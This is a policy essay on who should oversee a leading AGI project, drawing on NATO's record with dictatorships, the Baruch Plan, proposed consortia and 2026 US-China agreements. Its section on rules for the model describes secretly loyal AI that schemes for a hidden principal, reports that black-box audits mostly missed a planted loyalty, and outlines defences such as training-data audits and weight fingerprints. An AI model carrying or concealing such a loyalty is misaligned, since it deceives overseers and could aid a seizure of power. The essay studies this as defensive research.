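The claim about soldiers and officials comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that several governments are safer than one, because the others can oppose any member that turns authoritarian. In his proposal for an international project, MacAskill also predicts that partners will demand checks.

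### When nobody has to obey

Rulers depend on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Forethought argues that mature democracies rarely suffer military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Machines that obeyed one person would remove this obstacle to a coup. They wouldn't have to replace the whole army, since past plotters have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep other units from intervening.

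Military AI systems might be openly loyal to a leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government under military threat rushes to buy robot soldiers that must obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. A system might also be secretly loyal to whoever had it built, passing every test and later acting for them. Or a few officials might keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan a takeover or hack the armed forces.

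All this assumes AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, when the paper came out. Robot armies would also need factories, fuel and repairs, and people will probably do much of that work for some time. AI could replace officials sooner than soldiers. Governments leave many legal powers unused because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers selectively against opponents.

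Human refusal of illegal orders is an imperfect check, as more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. AI that reliably refused such orders might be a better check than frightened conscripts. That check would depend heavily on who decides what the AI will refuse, which is the best reason for involving more than one government.

### One leader or several

MacAskill and Hadshar worry that one AI project could gain power over the whole world, which goes beyond a national coup. In their scenario, the board of the first AGI project decides whom the AI obeys, and the AI then speeds up AI research so much that the project could disarm other military powers or stop them from building rival systems. Unless other countries acted quickly, the board would effectively become a world government. MacAskill and Hadshar call this scenario speculative, and it would require AI progress to be fast, sustained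 and concentrated in one project.

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) add a calculation in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a forum edition of the same note. They suppose that any democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If four leaders all had to agree, the chance would fall to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. The table extends their model to two other cases, keeping each leader's overall chance at 20%.

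| Who would have to go along with the abuse | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| One leader | 20% |
| Four leaders, deciding independently | 0.16% |
| Four leaders, with a 5% chance of a crisis that sways all of them | About 5% |
| The American president and at least five of eight partners, deciding independently | About 0.2% |

The 20% figure is only an illustration, but the comparison shows how much depends on leaders failing independently. A war could sway all of them, or one political movement could win power in several member countries. A reader of the forum edition pointed out that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with political opponents at home.

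The last row applies to major decisions, which need the agreement of six of the nine founders under Forethought's rule. But the United States would have a majority by itself on everyday decisions, and it could seize the data centres on its territory without any vote. Abuse by either route requires only one leader willing to abuse power, so the chance returns to 20% unless the partners' kill switches work.

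A joint project might also create the monopoly that makes abuse possible. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively argues for several competing projects rather than one. Rival developers have the expertise to notice wrongdoing in each other's systems and a commercial reason to expose it. They also compete to sell their models, which gives the rest of society access to powerful AI. A single project could promise to license its models widely and accept outside checks, but no competitor would take its customers if it broke those promises. Forethought had seen no plan that seemed close to strong enough to stop such a project from ignoring those checks once it became powerful.

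Shared oversight would also be technically harder if one project were far ahead of all others, because that project would have the best tools for finding a hidden loyalty in its own AI. Where several developers are equally capable, one company's AI can monitor another's in sensitive jobs.

MacAskill wants a temporary monopoly on AGI because it would let the project pause for a few months at a dangerous moment without a competitor catching up. But Forethought lists abuse of power among the plan's disadvantages compared with regulated private companies. The case for a joint project is therefore much stronger if the alternative is an American government monopoly than if it is several companies under effective laws. Allies could also share oversight without merging their projects, by giving each other rights over their military projects and leaving several developers in business, but they would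 lose much of the ability to pause.

### Would partners speak up?

Forethought gives two reasons to expect partners to demand checks. First, each country will fear that another might use the AI to dominate it. Second, few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random.

Fear of domination would lead partners to resist some abuses more than others. The Dutch would object if Washington used the AI to read their government's emails. But if a president used it to find pretexts for prosecuting American opponents, no partner's independence would be at stake, and a government that relied on American troops might decide not to object.

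NATO's treatment of Portugal offers some evidence. In the early 1970s Portugal was a dictatorship fighting colonial wars in Africa, and it hosted an air base in the Azores that the United States valued. According to *Accommodating and Confronting the Portuguese Dictatorship within NATO, 1970-1974*, Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands repeatedly tried to confront Portugal within the alliance. The larger members, including the United States, Britain, France and West Germany, blocked them, putting their own interests and the alliance's unity first. The three small countries spoke up even though they relied on American protection, so dependence doesn't always silence a partner, but their objections achieved little.

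Partners can also keep quiet about abuse because they stand to gain financially. After army officers seized power in Greece in April 1967, British officials still hoped to sell railway cars to the Greek state railways. Declassified UK quotes a brief to the chancellor, James Callaghan, which described the Treasury's interest as "to enter into working relations with the new regime". Partners in an AI project would stand to gain far more than an order for railway cars, which could give them a stronger reason to keep quiet.

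In both cases the offending government was a minor ally. Partners would probably find it harder to confront the United States, which would be running the project and defending many of them.

### Dictatorships and coups inside NATO

The preamble to NATO's founding treaty commits members to "democracy, individual liberty and the rule of law", but the treaty has no procedure for suspending or expelling a member that abandons them. Portugal was a founding member in 1949 and did not become a full democracy until 1976, according to Good Authority's *NATO members are supposed to be democratic. What happens when Turkey isn't?* Its own officers, tired of the colonial wars, overthrew the dictatorship in 1974. The Turkish army removed elected governments in 1960, 1971 and 1980, and Turkey remained a member throughout.

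The Greek case is the most revealing because the other NATO allies largely agreed about it. The colonels took power using an army emergency plan, code-named Prometheus, for putting down a communist uprising. Pedaliu's *A Discordant Note* finds that every member except Portugal was revolted by the regime, yet NATO was reluctant to put effective pressure on it, and two successive secretaries general worked to contain the dispute. The United States held back heavy weapons after the coup but resumed full deliveries in 1970. The regime collapsed in July 1974, after it had backed a coup in Cyprus and Turkey had then invaded the island.

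The Council of Europe handled the same regime differently. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands were able to bring complaints against Greece in September 1967 without waiting for a consensus, and an independent body, the European Commission of Human Rights, investigated. The Council of Europe's *Resolution DH (70) 1* (1970) records the formal decision that Greece had violated the human rights convention. But the decision took two and a half years. Greece had renounced the convention by then, and the colonels ruled for another four years.

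Turkey also suggests that foreign custody can keep weapons from coup plotters. In July 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces tried and failed to seize power. The authorities arrested the Turkish commander of Incirlik, an air base where the United States was thought to store nuclear bombs, and cut the base's mains electricity for about a week. American guards and coded locks would probably have kept the plotters from using any bombs there. NATO membership did not prevent the coup attempt or the government's later dismissal of more than 100,000 public employees. The United States, which had custody at Incirlik, was also the stronger ally, whereas foreign partners in an American AI project would be weaker than the United States.

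Reiter's *Why NATO Enlargement Does Not Spread Democracy* finds that the historical record does not establish a correlation between NATO membership and the spread of democracy. NATO never had a right to inspect or veto what members did at home, so this does not prove that oversight with those rights would fail. It is better evidence of what governments wanted. With the Soviet Union as a common enemy, they usually put the alliance's unity ahead of democracy in a member state, and partners in an AI project might do the same if they feared China.

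### Parliaments and courts

Even if governments do check one another, this is no substitute for parliaments and courts checking governments. In the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised that neither the United States nor Britain would use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Yet *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed. Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until Roosevelt had died.

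Shared oversight can even make parliamentary control harder, because ministers can cite their duties to allies as a reason not to answer. When Britain's House of Lords discussed Greece's place in NATO in December 1971, the minister replied that the proceedings of NATO's ministerial council were confidential (Hansard, 1971). Lord Brockway then asked whether Denmark and Norway had not repeatedly raised the matter there and "been brushed aside", and whether the North Atlantic Assembly had not expressed great concern.

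That body is now the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, made up of about 280 members of national parliaments, including opposition politicians. They can debate, visit member countries, question NATO officials and adopt recommendations, to which the secretary general replies. But the Assembly is legally separate from NATO and has no right to classified documents. It can't compel a minister to appear and has no vote on NATO's budget or operations. If its members suspected that a secret AI project was spying on an opposition party, they could publicise the suspicion but couldn't investigate it.

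They have more power at home, where their parliaments vote on budgets and, in some countries such as Germany, on military deployments.

A stronger parliamentary body would need its rights written into the project's founding treaty. Its members would need access to secret documents, security clearances that every partner accepted and technical staff who didn't work for the project. Opposition parties would need guaranteed seats. The body would need some power over decisions, such as approving the annual budget. The European Union has done part of this for Europol, its police agency. Since 2017 a joint group from the European and national parliaments has been able to question Europol's director and request documents, but it can't block the agency's decisions.

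A court would need access to secret evidence and the power to order an immediate halt. Someone would also have to bring the case, and people under secret surveillance seldom know they have a reason to sue. The treaty could let the project's auditors, or a minority of the parliamentary body, refer a case on their behalf.

Forethought wants any centralised project to be overseen by legislative committees and courts, "and ideally by allied nations". It also wants legislators from all major parties to know what the AI can do. Putting domestic checks ahead of allied oversight seems right for abuses at home, because an opposition party has a much stronger motive than a foreign ally to discover that the government is using AI against it.

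### Rules for the model, and hidden loyalties

Partners could also try to make the AI itself harder to misuse. Forethought recommends training models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone evade the project's security or build a loyalty into another model. No one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, so orders to large groups of weapons might need several officials' approval. The AI could also alert independent bodies, possibly including partner governments, if someone asked it to help with a coup.

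It is fairly easy to write a rule against a model being loyal to one person, but harder to write one against loyalty to one country, because a model that helps defend the United States has to favour it over an attacker. Partners might instead forbid the model to act against any member or to help one member escape the project's agreed controls. Even a good rule would be hard to apply if a president and a court each claimed to be acting lawfully in a constitutional crisis, or if a step towards dictatorship was legal.

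The rules also offer no protection if someone has secretly trained the model to ignore them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a sophisticated secret loyalty as one that makes a model scheme on someone's behalf in many situations, without a particular trigger. They think current models lack the awareness and independence to do this but may soon gain them. Their four defences are securing the systems used to build and run the model, auditing its training data, auditing the model itself and monitoring what it does in use. They consider all four significantly underdeveloped.

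*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports experiments in which black-box audits mostly missed a secret loyalty planted in a model, while checking the training data caught it. Partners who can only question a model could therefore miss such a loyalty. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code and its full history. The lead country would be very reluctant to give partners that much access.

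Some protection is much easier to provide. As soon as training ends, the project can calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the model. Partners could keep copies of the fingerprint and regularly check the model against it without learning anything useful about the weights. This would catch later tampering, but not a loyalty already present when the fingerprint was calculated.

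Auditors from partner countries would also have an independence that domestic auditors might lack. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to lead the defence against attackers such as foreign states, terrorists and disloyal insiders. But Forethought thinks that the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk of secret loyalties. If the government owns the project, the government's auditors may answer to the people they ought to suspect, while Dutch or Japanese auditors would not.

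### Bostrom's alternative: foreign shareholders

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom favours keeping AGI out of government ownership. One or more companies would develop it and sell shares to investors worldwide, including foreign governments and even rivals. Any one country's holding might be capped, for example at 20%. The host government, probably the United States, would set safety rules and could block dangerous products, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Treaties, data centres abroad and shutdown keys held by several countries could back up this promise.

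Bostrom argues that this model would make extreme concentrations of power less likely, because the company and the government would each have significant power and could resist the other. Rich and influential people, including Americans, would lose money if a president seized the company. The model also relies on property and company law, which courts already know how to enforce, and it could start at once because much of it already exists.

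He also compares how equally the model would spread ownership, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same share and 1 if one person has everything. He estimates that the world's shareholdings score 0.90 to 0.92. An American state project would score about 0.96, even if all Americans had an equal stake in it, because the other 95.8% of humanity would have none.

This difference is modest, and it is weak evidence about who would have control. Bostrom suggests several classes of share with, for example, 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Suppose the public owns 1 billion of the one-vote shares, friendly investors own 50 million of the ten-vote shares and the founders own 1 million of the thousand-vote shares. The founders would then have 40% of the votes with less than 0.1% of the shares. Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread too, but the founders would have good reasons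 to prefer something like this example.

Forethought objects that company boards were neither designed nor tested for governing political power. A chief executive whose AI had become powerful enough could outwit the board or ignore it. MacAskill and Hadshar also expect the government to take over a private project eventually, but in haste and without allies. Another reader of the forum edition pointed out that their own preference has a similar weakness, because no democracy has been tested with leaders who could gain so much power so quickly.

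Foreign shareholders might see very little of a company's military AI work. Bostrom explains that the United States can already restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information in companies that do sensitive defence work. He concedes that the US government might restrict sales of the best AI, and that rivals such as China might build their own even if they owned shares.

One advantage of Bostrom's model over a state project is that a company can refuse the government. But as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed, a refusal achieves little if the government can turn to other suppliers. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several. The government would find a single company's refusal much harder to get around, but that company's chief executive would also be much more dangerous.

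## An alliance project or one open to all countries

Bostrom would let even rival governments buy shares in an American AI company. Plans for a joint government project mostly exclude rivals, at least at first. An alliance can start sooner and share more secrets, but it would give no say to China, which the project might one day threaten, or to Brazil or Nigeria. A body open to every country would have to win over governments that spy on each other. American officials faced a similar choice in 1946, when only their country had the atomic bomb.

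### The Baruch Plan

A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal drew up the first American plan for international control of atomic energy. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the plan's ideas. Their March 1946 report argued that inspection alone would fail because, if governments ran their own uranium plants, all of them would be close to a bomb and inspectors would have to guess at each government's intentions.

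The report therefore proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous facilities, including uranium mines and the plants that make bomb material. Governments could still do safer work, such as medical research. Inspectors would no longer need to judge what a national uranium plant was for, because any such plant would break the rules. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries, so a government that seized the plants on its soil would not gain a monopoly.

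President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. He didn't specify the punishment, but against a great power it could easily have meant war.

The United States would keep making bombs until the control system was working, and only then dispose of its stockpile and hand over its knowledge. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits and give up its own programme while the Americans still had their bombs. Truman told Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. That month the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll.

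The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. A treaty would first ban atomic weapons and require their owners to destroy them within three months after it took effect. Governments would work out most of the controls later, and the veto would stay. The United States would have given up its bombs with little assurance that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

On 30 December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Moscow could count on only one other vote out of twelve, which is why it valued its veto. But the majority's approval meant little, because no plan could work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union vetoed the commission's proposals in the Security Council in 1948 and tested its first bomb the following year.

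Historians disagree about whether better terms could have saved the plan. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, argues that Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. Acheson blamed Baruch's punishment clause, which he thought added nothing useful and made a Soviet refusal almost certain. Barton Bernstein held both governments responsible, because neither would take the risks the other required. Holloway's explanation seems the strongest, because Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and softer wording on punishment would probably not have stopped it.

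Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the episode's relevance to AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology: Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2021). They found that fear of a technology can lead to broad support for radical proposals, but that the support may be shallow or cynical. For example, a government can back a plan because it expects its rival to refuse.

### The Outer Space Treaty

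The United States and the Soviet Union did agree on a much narrower treaty two decades later. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is open to every country, and more than 110 have joined. Article IV forbids members to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. It also bans military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies.

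The treaty allows armies to use satellites for spying, communications and navigation, and Article IV does not ban conventional weapons in orbit. It also does not cover a nuclear missile that passes through space on its way to a target. In 1967 the United States revealed that the Soviet Union was testing a weapon that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit. McNamara, still the American defence secretary, said this did not break the treaty.

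Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each government responsible for its country's activities in space, "whether such activities are carried on by governmental agencies or by non-governmental entities". Governments must authorise private missions and keep supervising them. A similar rule for AI would close the gap left by the European Union's AI Act, because a state would be responsible for a model whether it built the model itself or hired a contractor. The rule would not settle who could enforce that responsibility against the state.

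Under Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty, countries must open their stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon to one another's representatives. Visitors must give reasonable notice, and the right depends on reciprocity. It doesn't extend to satellites in orbit, where most military activity in space takes place. Nobody has built a Moon base, so the article is poor evidence that governments would admit foreign visitors to a working military site.

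Governments mostly rely on their own intelligence to check the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. That was tolerable in 1967 because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union much wanted such weapons, since missiles on the ground were cheaper and more accurate. The ban may now be at risk. In 2024, American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, and that April Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban.

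An AI treaty of this kind would ban a few uses that neither the United States nor China strongly wants, such as letting AI launch a nuclear weapon. It would be far easier to negotiate than a Baruch Plan for AI, but it would not slow a race to build the most capable model.

### One facility for the whole world

The closest AI counterpart to Baruch's authority is the single secure facility that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). It would have the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Member countries would outlaw all other training runs above a set size and order cloud companies to block them. To make the ban last, they would keep a directory of AI chips and refuse to export chips, designs or chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

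Research at MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. The staff would try to build equally capable systems that were provably safe, and would move on to stronger ones only if they succeeded. Otherwise they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, such as tools for finding medicines, which the consortium could share with every member at little extra cost.

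Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, with the computers cut off from the internet and the scientists' work compartmentalised. They also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, because a single centre might discourage new ideas. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people, as evidence that a big project can keep a secret. The example is weak because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed a great deal of information about it to the Soviet Union.

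A facility that admitted scientists from every country would be harder to protect, so the paper proposes "broad participation in the moratorium, but narrow participation in the most advanced research". Under MAGIC, every country would then be subject to the ban, but only some would take part in the advanced research. The others would have given up their own frontier research in return for a promise to share the results. Nuclear safeguards rest on a similar bargain, but they allow countries without nuclear weapons to build their own nuclear power stations.

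The proposed limit on training outside the project was 10²⁴ calculations. That was near the frontier in 2023, but companies have since published the weights of models trained with several times as many. A ban would make it illegal to train more such models, but it would not stop people from running or adapting the copies they already had. The paper does not address how governments might come to accept the ban or enforce it in law.

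### A halt run by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues drafted an international agreement in November 2025. An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Other countries with enough power or leverage could join the council later. Members of the agreement would stop building advanced AI, possibly for decades, rather than build it together.

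The draft uses two limits, both much lower than the scale of today's largest runs:

- Training with more than 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would need neither.

The plan would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. If each chip does roughly 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, a secret cluster of 16 would cross the lower limit in about a week but would need about two years to reach the upper one. A government with many such clusters could go faster if it could link them, which is why the plan relies so heavily on finding chips.

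The rules would bind governments as well as companies, so training for national-security projects would not be exempt. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, which let people get more from the same chips. Inspectors would check this research mainly through interviews and whistleblowers, and the restrictions on it may be the hardest to enforce because a few researchers working on algorithms need much less electricity than a training run.

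Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that the agreement has to cover the whole world. They count the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks and acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

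Under this design, China would not be a permanent minority in a body full of American allies, as the Soviet Union was in 1946, and the United States and China could each do their own checking. Most other governments would have less control than they might get in an allied project. The Netherlands, for instance, would have one founder's vote out of nine under MacAskill's plan, but no seat on the original council under this design.

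The proposals would treat countries outside very differently.

| Proposal | Who decides | What an outside country faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belfield's allied project | Washington, after notifying or consulting partners | Less access to the best chips, and perhaps an offer of mutual monitoring |
| MacAskill's project | Members, with the United States holding 52% | Part of a 10% share if it stays in good standing, but perhaps no vote |
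| MAGIC | The consortium's members | No chips, no large training runs and no share of the benefits until it joins |
| The US-China halt | The Executive Council | Pressure to join, including sanctions and visa bans, and disruption of any forbidden project |

A plan meant to include every country can therefore be harsher on one that refuses to join than an alliance would be. An allied project could go ahead if Brazil stayed neutral, but a worldwide halt would have to keep Brazil from doing a training run. The draft's provision for disrupting forbidden work serves the same purpose as Baruch's punishment clause. The two superpowers might well enforce it against a small country, but they couldn't easily enforce it against each other.

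### The call of September 2026

Heads of government have begun to ask for some kind of universal body. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched an appeal on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) bears the names of 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Spain, Singapore, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa.

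The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks that governments coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

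Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison raises a recurring problem for military oversight, because the agency's inspectors mostly leave military work alone. The call's demands that AI remain under human control and comply with international law would also apply to an army, but its request for testing is addressed to companies. A defence ministry that trained its own model could therefore argue that the request did not cover it.

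The most important governments did not sign. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted the following day that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. Of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan, only Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and Germany were original signatories. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement of his own while Britain chaired the G20.

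The call is not binding, and the Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out that it creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he instead wants existing laws enforced now and executives threatened with prison. That might work on companies, but it would do little about a government project, because the government would have to prosecute its own officials.

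The September appeal has had some follow-up. On 9 November, the Élysée, the French president's office, published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the appeal and commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has suggested a UN framework convention like the one on climate change. A framework convention sets general aims first and leaves binding limits to later agreements, so countries could join before settling the hard questions about military AI.

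### Would an allied project frighten rivals less?

Until a universal body exists, China would have to decide how to respond to an American or allied project. Belfield argues that an allied project would alarm China less, because an American president who wanted to use advanced AI for a surprise attack would have to hide the plan from allies with staff inside the project, or persuade them to go along with it. Either should be harder than keeping a secret within one government.

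Historical cases only moderately support the argument that partners make a surprise less likely. The allies' quarrel over defending Turkey in 2003 became public within days, so a rival could see that NATO was divided. But in October 1956 Britain, France and Israel planned a joint attack on Egypt and hid the plan from the United States until the fighting began. In Kosovo the United States kept its stealth-bomber missions out of the orders it shared with its allies. Partners make a surprise less likely only if they see the operational planning and would object to it. In a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing might expect Japan and Australia to take the American side rather than object.

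Sharing control can also frighten a rival more than leaving it with one country. Soviet leaders objected strongly to the proposed Multilateral Force because it would have brought West Germany closer to nuclear weapons, even though every participant would have had a veto over firing the force's missiles. They resisted a non-proliferation treaty while the scheme survived. China might likewise object to a project that gave Japan access to the most powerful military AI.

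Chinese officials already object to exclusive technology alliances. At the UN Security Council in September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised "exclusive small circles" that force countries to pick sides, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). He was referring to Pax Silica, an American effort to make supply chains for chips and AI less dependent on China. He also called for a consensus-based global framework, which would give Beijing a veto.

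The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* describes the founding of China's own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization, on 29 July 2026, which extends China's influence over AI beyond its borders. The Soviet Union similarly responded to Intelsat by creating its own satellite organisation. The same article explains why China distrusts calls to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed pacing AI development while tightening export controls to preserve the democracies' lead, which Chinese state media called a Cold War playbook. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko might have recognised the complaint, because a freeze favours whoever is ahead when it begins.

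Belfield's argument concerns intentions, but China would also worry about what the project could do. Suppose China thinks that a purely American project has a 30% chance of achieving decisive superiority, and that the United States would then be 40% likely to use it against China. The combined risk is 12%. Partners might raise the chance of superiority to 50% by adding chips, money and researchers. If they also cut the chance of hostile use to 20%, the combined risk falls to 10%, and Belfield is right. If they cut it only to 30%, the combined risk rises to 15%. With these invented numbers, partners reassure China only if they bring the chance of hostile use below 24%.

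### Sabotage

A frightened rival could try to stop the project by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let another gain overwhelming superiority through AI without responding. They expect rivals to escalate from spying to covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and eventually to physical attacks on data centres. In the resulting standoff, each side holds back because it expects the other to sabotage any bid for dominance. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

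The theory counts against an openly declared "Manhattan Project", which would need enormous buildings that satellites can see. It could count even more against an allied project. Pooling the resources of nine countries might bring the project closer to dominance sooner, and a rival that feared missing its last chance would have reason to act early.

But an alliance project would be harder to sabotage. If half the chips were in partner countries, a rival would have to damage sites in several of them to stop the work. A missile strike on a Dutch data centre would be an attack on a NATO member, and one on a Japanese data centre would risk war with both Japan and the United States. Covert cyberattacks carry less risk, so dispersal would probably push a rival towards those. Dispersal also makes theft easier, and a rival that could steal the model would have less reason to destroy it, though few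 people would choose dispersal for that reason.

The theory has weak points. Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone recognises a nuclear attack, whereas a rival would have to judge from outside whether a training run was about to produce something decisive. It could strike on a false alarm, or miss a breakthrough in algorithms that needed no extra chips. Sabotage might also delay a project by only a few weeks. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make clear in advance how their responses would escalate, and to build data centres away from cities. Those measures would make an attack less deadly, but would not help a rival judge how advanced the model inside was.

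The allied project could leave its rivals less to guess about by publishing its rules and announcing large training runs in advance, and partner governments could confirm the announcements. Beijing would discount anything American allies said, but lying would at least require several governments to give the same false account.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China have taken a few small steps to avoid a crisis over AI. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The American fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026),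 refers throughout to "super intelligence". The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has nearly the same sentences but uses the term "artificial intelligence".

The United States and China have not settled what would count as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

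Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that relations would allow. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump was blunter about why he did not want deeper cooperation: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." His reasoning resembles Truman's in 1946.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting. In the vaguer Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In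 Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

An earlier promise was narrower and clearer. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their summaries, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The 2026 agreement could cover much more, depending on what "major" and "involved" mean. For example, a human might count as "involved" if an officer approves a cyber campaign and an AI system later chooses its targets. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

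### Living alongside an allied project

An allied project could exist alongside these arrangements. During the Cold War, the United States built up NATO while making separate deals with Moscow. The two governments set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The AI incident channel closely resembles the 1971 agreement. Neither deal required NATO to admit the Soviet Union or disband.

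Partners would still need some rules of their own, because they are not part of the channel between Washington and Beijing. Accidents already affect them. VOA reports that Australia blamed an OpenAI agent for breaching a government health data portal, and the channel doesn't cover incidents between allies. If a model running in Germany damaged a Chinese hospital, China would presumably call Washington. The German government would want to be told at the same time, and to have a say in what the Americans told Beijing about a site in Germany.

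Originator control could slow down a warning to China, so the partners could agree beforehand on a short list of facts that anyone may send in an emergency, such as which systems the model has reached and how to block it. The list would leave out anything about how the model works.

An allied project could also make the promise of human control more believable. Its members could write it into their founding agreement, define what counts as a major operation, and let partner officials check that a named person had approved each one. China would not see the evidence, and would know only that several governments had access to it and that any of them could complain.

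A worldwide halt would be much harder to reconcile with an allied project. MacAskill's plan would let members train models with up to 10²⁷ calculations without the project's approval, a thousand times the threshold at which the November 2025 draft would ban training. If the United States and China signed something like that draft, the allied project would have to stop training frontier models. Its data centres might still be useful for running existing models, monitored by a council on which America's partners had no seat.

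## Would the leading country agree, and keep its word?

The United States can build frontier AI without giving any ally a vote on it. Partners that want formal rights must therefore offer something it needs or credibly threaten to withhold something, and then get it to keep its promise once it needs them less. Washington tested its allies' bargaining power in 2026, when it cut them off from two leading models and then let some back in. Britain's dealings with the United States over the atomic bomb between 1943 and 1958 show how long such a promise can last.

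### What partners can offer

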